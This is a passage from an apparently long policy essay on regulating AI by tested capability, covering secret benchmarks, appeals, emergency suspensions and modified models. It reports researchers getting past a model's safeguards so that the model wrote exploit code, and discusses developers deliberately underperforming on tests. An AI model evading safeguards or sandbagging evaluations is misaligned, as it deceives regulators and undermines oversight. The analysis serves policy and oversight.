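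The Court left open whether some regulations might not need publishing, and it did not declare this one invalid. The parent regulation also required secrecy for "performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment", which authorities could share only with interested parties who needed to know. These tests are more like a withheld test set than the list of banned objects is, because they are used to judge a product. The Court had no need to rule on them, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a secret test can place duties on the product's maker.

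A later dispute concerned test methods directly. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them with methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The EU has not published these methods in its Official Journal. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted a different method because the ISO one takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ISO methods bind manufacturers, who can get the official text from national standards bodies, but do not bind the public generally (*Filter cigarettes*, 2022).

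When the case returned four years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) that people who have had access to the official text can't insist on another method just because that text isn't in the Official Journal. But access to the standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must bear the cost.

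The EU could therefore probably put the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring formula for an AI test in a separate technical document, as long as every developer could read it for free. The cigarette judgments give less support for withholding the questions, because any laboratory with the ISO text and the right equipment can measure a cigarette, but a developer can't run a test without the questions.

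The Court's 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) concerned access to documents, not whether they were binding. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four European standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court overturned the refusal because such standards form part of EU law and the public interest in seeing them outweighed the commercial interests.

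The 2024 judgment did not decide whether copyright protects the standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026), European standards bodies with an interest in the answer, note that the Court left that question open again in the cigarette case. The 2024 judgment also didn't consider secrecy for safety reasons. The EU's rules on access to documents have a separate exception for public security, which applies even if there is a strong public interest in disclosure.

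If a court regarded withheld questions as part of the law, *Heinrich* would be a serious obstacle. A legislature can reduce this risk by making the legal rule a stated level of ability, measured by a published method, and using the questions only to gather evidence. Drivers don't need to know where the police will measure their speed, because the limit is on a sign and the car has a speedometer. Developers likewise need both a published cut-off and a way to measure their own models against it.

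### Two American disputes

Detroit Edison, an electricity company, used aptitude tests to choose staff to maintain the instruments at its power plants. In 1971, ten employees at one plant applied for six of these jobs. None reached the required score of 10.3, and the company hired other people. The applicants' union argued that the test was unfair and asked for the questions and answer sheets.

The company had already given the union studies of how well the test predicted job performance. It later provided sample questions, details of the scoring and the applicants' raw scores without their names. It also offered to show the full test to a psychologist chosen by the union, but the union refused. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ordered the company to give the questions directly to the union.

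In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the order to deliver the test questions directly to the union. The test was reliable only if applicants couldn't prepare for it, and the Court doubted that anyone could enforce the limits on the union's use of the questions. The Sixth Circuit, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, then refused to enforce direct delivery.

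The decision gives some support to secret questions, but it concerned an employer's duty to share information with a union. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether a government may impose legal duties based on a secret test. It also couldn't consider whether the union needed the questions, because the company hadn't raised that point with the Board. An arbitrator's finding that the test was fair and predicted performance well also weakened the union's case. At oral argument, the company's lawyer accepted that a "very suspect" test should go to a psychologist chosen by the union.

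According to Education Week (2017), Houston's school district relied heavily on "value-added" scores from 2011 to 2016 and could dismiss teachers because of them. These scores estimate how much each teacher improves students' test results. An outside company, the SAS Institute, calculated them. Courthouse News reports that SAS treated its scoring algorithms as trade secrets and would not share them even with the district, so teachers couldn't tell whether an error had lowered their scores.

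The teachers' union sued, claiming that the district had denied them due process, the fair procedure the US Constitution requires before a government takes someone's liberty or property. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas recognised a tension between that right and the "understandable secrecy" of private companies' algorithms. The judge refused to dismiss the claim about fair procedure but didn't order SAS to publish its formula. The two sides settled that October, before a trial could decide whether the district had violated the Constitution. The American Federation of Teachers, whose local branch had brought the case, said the district would have to stop dismissing teachers over these scores because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

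An AI developer might find a due process claim harder to bring, because new regulatory duties don't take away property as clearly as dismissal does. Still, the two cases support publishing the scoring rule even when the questions are secret. Detroit Edison withheld the questions, the answer sheets and the names attached to the scores, but the union could still study the scoring procedure and the evidence behind the test. Houston's teachers couldn't check the calculation, so they had no way to show that a score was wrong.

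### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Contamination justifies keeping questions secret only while the regulator is still using them. Some questions about weapons may remain dangerous to publish for much longer. Publishing a question about why a particular step in growing a pathogen fails, together with its answer, would teach readers something about how to grow it. Even without the answer, the question could show a would-be attacker which obstacles experts consider important.

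The regulator can still describe the subject broadly, for example as solving problems in laboratory work with viruses, and publish sample questions about less dangerous topics. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, similarly asks about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, with sensitive material removed before release. Before relying on such samples, the regulator would have to show that models' scores on them rise and fall with their scores on the secret questions.

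Officials may be tempted to classify too much, since secrecy also hides their mistakes. Many cybersecurity questions stop being dangerous once users have installed a fix. The regulator should therefore have to justify indefinite secrecy for each question, rather than for a whole test.

### How to make a secret test fairer

Four remedies can make up for some of what secrecy takes away.

| Remedy | What the developer can find out | Suitable for weapons questions? |
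| --- | --- | --- |
| Public practice set of equal difficulty | Roughly what its model will score | Only with safer substitutes |
| Publishing retired questions | Whether past questions and answers were sound | No |
| Inspection by a cleared expert | Whether the questions and marking are sound | Yes |
| Publishing a fingerprint beforehand | Whether anyone changed the test | Yes, if an expert checks it |

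The practice set does the most to make the rule foreseeable, because developers can use it to check how close a model is to the cut-off. But the regulator has to prove that it is as hard as the withheld set. If the regulator wrote 200 programs together and divided them at random, a model that solved 120 of them would typically have scores on the two halves that differed by about 7 points, which is too much near a cut-off. The regulator could narrow the difference by pairing programs that similar numbers of models have solved and putting one from each pair in each set. It could then check that the sets match by testing other models that finished training before it published anything.

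Developers will eventually train on the practice set, deliberately or not, and their practice scores will then tend to be higher than their official ones. This isn't a serious problem for foreseeability, because an inflated practice score gives a developer too much warning rather than too little.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest combining public questions with "hidden test sets", which the regulator would use to look for overfitting or deliberate underperformance. Suppose a developer reports 50 out of 100 on the public set and the regulator finds 68 on a hidden set of equal difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 comparisons, so the regulator should investigate whether the developer trained the model to fail the public questions. A much higher score on the public set would suggest memorization. Under the proposal's rule on precedence, the regulator's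 68 would replace the developer's 50 if both used the same methods. The rule doesn't address a hidden score that is lower than the public one, but the hidden score should still decide coverage, provided that the regulator has shown that the two sets are equally hard.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could also offer hidden benchmarks through an API, a connection between computer systems. This would avoid publishing the questions, but if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every question it receives. The regulator would need to run the model on computers the regulator controls, or use new questions for that developer's next model.

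Publishing retired questions lets anyone look for errors in the answer key and unfair marking, but writing replacements is expensive. If the regulator replaced 25 of 100 questions every six months, it would have to write 50 new ones a year for each test. It couldn't replace the whole test at once, because it needs some of the old questions to link scores on the next version to scores on the current one.

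An expert with a security clearance can inspect questions that the regulator can never publish. Much as in Detroit Edison's offer, the developer would choose the expert, who would also need the right scientific knowledge. The expert could check the answers, check whether the model received credit for correct ones, and report the findings in any appeal. But the expert couldn't discuss a disputed question freely with the developer's engineers, who may know best why the model answered as it did. For some kinds of weapons, there may also be very few suitable experts who haven't worked for the regulator or a rival company.

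A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can practically construct another file with the same string. Before testing a model, the regulator would publish the fingerprint of the file containing the questions, answers and marking rules. Later, anyone with access to the file could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the regulator had not changed the file after seeing the model's results.

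The regulator should make a separate fingerprint for each question, so that it can reveal one without revealing the rest. Before making each fingerprint, it should add a long random number to the question. Otherwise, someone could guess the wording of a short question and use the fingerprint to confirm the guess. The fingerprint proves only that the test stayed the same, so someone still has to read the file to find any questions with wrong answers.

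## Challenging a classification

A developer needs a way to get its model's classification changed if its expert finds wrong answers in a secret test's answer key. It might also accept the score but argue that the model is harmless or that the test measured the wrong thing. These objections usually go first to the authority that made the decision and then to a court. The process can take months, so the law has to specify whether the developer's duties apply in the meantime.

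### The European route

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can first contest its model's classification as a systemic risk when it notifies the Commission of the model. Article 52 lets the provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to prove this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the classification stands. The article sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

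The wording of Article 52 doesn't fit an objection based on low test scores very well. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, but the run goes badly and the model scores far below the leading models. The company wants to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act only presumes from the compute. But Article 52 describes a model that has these capabilities and is harmless anyway. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines help the company because they treat actual or forecast benchmark results as relevant evidence of a model's capabilities.

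A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A better test of the same model might count as such a reason, but an error in the answer key that already existed at designation arguably would not. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider that notified the Commission of its own model and had its arguments rejected.

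The other option is to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which a provider must do within two months and ten days of being notified. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the provider would have to sue by about 11 May but couldn't request a reassessment until 1 September. The provider therefore can't wait for the result of a reassessment before deciding whether to sue.

EU judges don't usually replace a technical assessment with their own. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a company merger, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. A provider could probably win by showing that the Commission had ignored a conflicting result or relied on a broken test harness. It would have less chance if the results could reasonably be read either way. The provider's duties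 continue during the case unless the court suspends them, which it rarely does to prevent purely financial losses.

### Emergency orders in US bills

US courts normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can overturn a decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored important evidence or didn't explain its reasoning. Judges generally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided, so a developer should submit its own test results before then. The agency also needs to keep good records. In a separate dispute from early 2026 over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record the government produced to justify the designation as "slim".

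Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would create a faster procedure for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that, in a single incident, the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

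The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. But the Secretary would also decide the outcome, so the developer would in effect be appealing to the official who issued the order.

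A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The Secretary would need a written finding to replace it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the risk, the finding would have to include an assessment using them. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish such methods, so a final order might not rest on a test.

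No court could review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, most challenges would apparently never reach a judge. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's court review but omits the limit on challenging provisional orders. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

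Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to CNA. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that this standard is high and that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it. Going to court first needn't be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day. But a judge acting that quickly would have to assess unfamiliar test evidence, perhaps after hearing only the government.

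### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has already made a developer withdraw two models, without using either procedure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

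The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter cited a rule on foreign military intelligence and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

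The main evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but other researchers could repeat them on the public models if they had Amazon's report.

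Test results therefore played a part, but the government didn't publicly cite a score or a cut-off. Amazon's finding was about Fable's safeguards, so it doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is unclear whether anyone in government had checked Amazon's finding before the order. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

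Anthropic had few legal options because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on procedure and court review. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, recommended repealing the exemption in an earlier export law. A company can still try to argue that an order goes beyond the statute. Harvard Law Review doubts, for example, that letting a foreigner send questions to a model counts as an export, because the user never sees the model's weights or code.

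Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, was the first to challenge the order in court. It sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Negotiation ended the suspension within three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026).

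Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, as The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports.

The controls lasted 18 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have lasted as long, and courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. But the Secretary would have had to describe the danger and say what would end the order, and Anthropic could have seen the evidence by asking for a hearing. The bill would also stop agencies from using other powers, such as export controls, against a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency might avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

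### Who should bear the doubt

A fair procedure doesn't remove the uncertainty in a test, so the law also has to say who loses when doubt remains. Take a score within the margin of error of the cut-off. Let *H* be the harm of wrongly exempting a dangerous model and *C* the cost of wrongly imposing a duty on a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the model's true ability is at or above the cut-off, the duty is worth imposing when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

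*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The table applies this to the 100 flawed programs, with a cut-off of 60 and invented costs. The last column gives the lowest score that meets the required probability, allowing only for chance error and assuming nothing else is known about the model.

| Duty | Cost of each mistake | Probability needed | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report and test again | Wrongly exempting is 9 times worse | 10% | 54 |
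| Add safeguards before release | Equal | 50% | 60 |
| Suspend a model on sale | Wrongly suspending is 3 times worse | 75% | 64 |

A model that scores 56 would have to take more tests but could go on sale without the extra safeguards. Suspending a model normally requires the strongest evidence, because it also hurts customers who depend on the model. But if the feared harm is large enough, wrongly exempting a model from suspension is worse than wrongly suspending it. This is the best argument for letting an official act before a hearing.

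If one competent team solves 70 programs with a model and another solves 50 using a different harness, the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do. The regulator should have to show that a third team can reproduce that score from the first team's records. Until then, only the lighter duties should apply, such as reporting and keeping the weights secure. Once the score has been reproduced, a developer who challenges it should have to prove contamination, cheating or a marking error.

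A developer may also accept its score but argue that the test doesn't measure the danger, perhaps because attacking small programs is much easier than attacking a bank. The regulator should have to answer this objection when it adopts the test, since the objection applies to every developer. After that, a developer should have to show that its own model is an exception, and its duties should continue until it does. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it accepted that Fable had found the flaws but said that weaker models could find them too. That is a good reason not to suspend one company's model, but it could also mean that the other models need safeguards.

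The model may also have changed since the test. The earlier result should stand until a new test replaces it, because the developer knows what it changed and can show the effect. But the developer should be able to get a decision quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary 14 days to answer a request to lift an emergency order, whereas a provider in the EU must wait six months after a designation before it can ask for a reassessment. A change may justify lifting some restrictions but not others. Anthropic's new filter was a reason to restore access to Fable, but not to relax security for its weights, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

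While a dispute is open, the developer can usually maintain monitoring and security measures at a modest cost and drop them if it wins. A duty to publish confidential information should take effect only after the decision, because the developer can't make the information secret again.

### When outsiders say a model was left out

A developer won't challenge a decision that exempts its own model, so the law needs to let others raise the issue. In the EU, a panel of independent scientific experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. If a university lab used a better harness and got a much higher score than the developer did, it could take its results to the panel. The Commission may then designate the model as systemic-risk, but Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't require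 it to.

Outsiders would have trouble challenging a classification decision in court. The EU's courts generally let someone challenge a decision addressed to another party only if the decision affects the challenger directly and individually. US federal courts require a concrete injury. Legion could point to its contract to use Fable, but a researcher who only thinks that a model is dangerous would have a much weaker case.

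Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But this would not help with an efficient model from a small company, because the company would have no duty to hire a verifier.

Regulators also need to check outside warnings before acting on them. Amazon had a commercial interest in Anthropic, as it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing. When Anthropic withdrew its models, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. An alert should include the prompts, the test harness and the full transcripts, and disclose any financial interest. Except in an emergency, the regulator should rerun the test and hear from the developer before imposing any duties. It should also have to answer each alert by a set date and give reasons, so that an outsider whose alert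 it rejects knows what further evidence to collect.

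## Fine-tuned, merged and otherwise modified models

A test result describes one version of a model. Developers usually keep training a model after testing it, customers adapt it, and anyone can change it if the weights are public. A capability trigger therefore needs rules on when a modified model can keep the original's result and who runs new tests when it can't.

### What a cheap change can do

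Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the training before it. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and making it reason for longer brought the score to 56.7 percent.

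Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Alibaba's original training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The fine-tuning therefore added less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Qwen probably had much of the ability already, and testers might have found it by fine-tuning the model in the same way before anyone released a modified version.

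Google's Gemini had written the solutions, so this was also a case of distillation. DeepSeek used the method on a larger scale that month, training small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its large model R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the same contest, close to R1's 79.8 percent. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of that size with extensive reinforcement learning, the model scored only 47 percent. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and training made three passes through the data, the distillation would have taken only about 0.1 percent of the compute originally used to train the Qwen model.

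Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and needs no further training. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported in 2025 that it had merged a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models. The merged model solved about half of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best of the three originals solved 30 percent. Sakana AI had to try many mergers to find a good one.

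Adding tools to a model or changing its harness doesn't change the weights or use training compute, but it can matter as much as modifications that do. In 2026, for example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission (2025), in its July guidelines on general-purpose models, counts everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life. An earlier draft would have let a provider's own changes create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout that life, so an old test result may not stay valid even though the model counts as the same one.

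Anyone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson explaining that businesses making small modifications shouldn't be unduly burdened.

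Muennighoff and colleagues would have needed almost 50,000 times as much compute to reach a third of Qwen's training compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this one-third threshold, which it describes as forward-looking. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the threshold as a rule of thumb. On that reading, a modification that used little compute but added a dangerous skill might count, but the guidelines give no method for measuring such a change.

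A modifier that can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model must use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 if it is any other general-purpose model. If a developer trained a systemic-risk model with 5 × 10^25 operations and kept this secret, a customer that couldn't estimate the figure would become a provider after modifying the model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.7 × 10^25. The developer's secrecy would make the threshold five times lower for that customer.

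The rule also has a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each use 30 percent of the compute behind the version they start from, the total compute more than doubles. But none of them passes the one-third threshold unless the law measures each change against the original model.

Under the guidelines, a merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train the models it combines. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each are below the 10^25 presumption threshold, but a merger of them would be above it. If both came from the same open model, the guidelines don't specify whether to count their shared training once or twice. A distilled model's total, by contrast, excludes the compute used to train its teacher. The developer must count the compute used to generate private training examples, even those it discards, but not that used for examples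 that are already public. DeepSeek's method could therefore produce a highly capable model while adding little to the official total.

### Cumulative counting in the United States

American definitions add the computing operations used in later training to those of the original run. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act do this, much as California does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can therefore push a model over 10^26 operations when the original training did not.

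It is less clear who would then have duties. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Neither company used that much itself, so arguably neither is a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would be the provider of a new model, because it added more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

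New York briefly had a rule for distilled models in the original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, distillation meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". The rule therefore involved comparing the two models' capabilities, but it did not specify a test or how similar the capabilities had to be.

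The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the distillation clause before the law took effect. From 1 January 2027, New York will cover a distilled model only if it passes the same compute threshold as any other model. This leaves out many efficient models, but the old clause also had a weakness, because text written by leading models is now common online and most new models probably learn from some of it. Distillation from a covered model would work better as a reason to test the new model than as a reason to regulate it outright.

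### "Substantial modification"

New York also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar duty but defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature. The definition is broader than the EU's one-third rule in that it can cover tools and public release, which use no training compute. It is also circular, since a developer has to know whether a change calls for an assessment before it knows whether the change is substantial.

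The definition also seems to miss retraining that doesn't change how a model is deployed. If a developer improved a model's hacking skill and offered it through the same service, the developer would have to report only if the result counted as a "new" model. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more precise criteria, which could close this gap.

### Measuring whether a model has changed

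Training compute is only a proxy for a change in behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers how to measure the change itself. It is in the same series as Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate the model's level in four broad cognitive domains before and after the modification, then add up the differences:

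*d* = |*C*₁ − *C*₁′| + |*C*₂ − *C*₂′| + |*C*₃ − *C*₃′| + |*C*₄ − *C*₄′|

If the levels go from 4.0, 3.5, 4.2 and 3.0 to 4.3, 3.5, 4.0 and 3.1, the distance is 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider using only the largest difference, here 0.3, but prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. Using the sum would help with the chain of three companies, as long as the law measured the distance from the version that testers originally examined.

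The other direct method compares the two models' answers to each question. It uses a statistic from Goel and colleagues, called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*)

Suppose both versions get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. Unrelated models with that accuracy would give the same answer about 65 percent of the time. If the two versions agree on 85 percent, *κ* is 0.57, where 1 would mean identical answers. Their scores are the same, but one has clearly changed. (The full statistic also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

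Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles over CAPA because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. They acknowledge the drawback that a model that improves at only a few specific tasks wouldn't count as new.

Both methods require testing, so the paper also considers predicting the change in profile from facts about the modification, such as its cost, its compute or the amount and variety of the data. It proposes experiments to find out which of these facts predict the change. For example, researchers could store the parameters of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and see whether the precision predicts the change. The proposal treats each technique separately, because some kinds of fine-tuning achieve more than others with the same compute. The direction of the change also matters,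 because adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues haven't run these experiments or set a threshold for either approach. They regard the threshold as a policy choice that also needs data on how many modified models each option would cover. The EU's one-third rule rests on a similar prediction, since the European Commission expects that much extra training to change a model significantly. That is plausible, but smaller amounts may do so too.

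### A different model or a more dangerous one

Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately do not address whether a modification turns a model into one with systemic risk. That question needs its own test. Suppose, for example, that the law treats a model as new if its profile moves by more than 1.0, and applies safety duties to any model that solves 60 of the 100 flawed programs.

| Version | Change in profile | Programs solved | New model? | Safety duties? |
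| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 45 | No | No |
| Fine-tuned on attack code | 0.2 | 65 | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned for customer service | 1.6 | 10 | Yes | No |

The second version might agree with the original on 99 percent of general questions, which would give a *κ* of about 0.97. Under either general measure, it would keep the original's result, although it is the only dangerous version of the three. The customer service version has lost skills in every area, and a full safety evaluation of it would be wasted.

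It is reasonable to decide who must update a model's technical documentation by whether the model is new, but for a capability trigger, the regulator has to rerun the tests for the particular danger. Removing a model's refusals is a special case because it makes the model more dangerous in practice but should barely change the result of a sound capability evaluation.

Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous subject doesn't always make it much more capable. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High danger level. This is one company's test of its own product, but it suggests that a cheap modification won't necessarily yield 20 extra programs.

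### Who should retest an open model

If people published 5,000 modified versions of an open model in a year, testing them all would take about 5,500 full-time staff, at the earlier estimate of 240 working days for a full evaluation. Most of that work would be pointless, because changing the file format doesn't affect behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that lowering the precision of the parameters or removing some of them will usually make a model worse.

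The original developer can do much of the testing in advance, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the law counts the best result that a defined team can get with a stated budget, and the budget covers fine-tuning, one evaluation also covers most cheap modifications. Suppose the team spends €1 million and gets the model to solve 50 programs. Someone who spends €500 on fine-tuning is unlikely to do better, so their version could rely on the original's result, much as bridging rules let makers of chemical mixtures reuse tests of similar mixtures. Testing by the original developer is also the only kind that helps against criminals, who won't report their modifications. It has to happen before release because nobody can recall published weights.

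But the developer can't foresee everything, because fine-tuning methods improve and someone may merge the model with another that didn't exist when the tests took place. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The European Commission similarly defends the one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk.

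People who modify a model know what data they used and what they were trying to achieve, so they are better placed to notice a new danger. But while a large company can pay for tests, a student who shares a fine-tuned model online usually can't, and requiring everyone who modifies a model to test it would mostly discourage harmless work. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer should have the duty to test, even if the customer chose the data, because the developer still holds the weights and can run automatic tests on every version.

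A third option is to require new tests only after listed changes. The list could include training on attack code or dangerous biology, merging with or distilling from a model above the cut-off, adding tools that let a model act on other computers, and any modification that costs more than the original testers' budget. The EU already has a narrower rule of this type. A provider whose model the Commission has accepted as posing no systemic risk must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

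Lists go out of date, and modifiers can misdescribe their data. The regulator should therefore be able to add to the list quickly and test a sample of the versions whose modifiers claim an exemption, starting with the most downloaded.

The three duties work best together. The original developer would test the effects of cheap modifications before release, and modifiers would run a short test for the relevant danger after a listed change. Only versions that scored high on the short test would need a full evaluation. If 200 of the 5,000 versions involved a listed change and ten of those scored high, the full evaluations would take 2,400 working days, or about a year's work for 11 staff. Small modifiers would still need help, and the regulator could provide the short test as free software or run it for them.

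## What an outside inspector or treaty partner can check

A regulator can test a sample of models only if it can find them and tell which one it is testing. Whether training compute is easier to verify than capability depends on who is checking, as the earlier comparison of a cloud company and a university lab suggested. Compute is often said to be easier, and Pistillo and colleagues count being "verifiable after training" among its advantages.

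### The traces that training leaves

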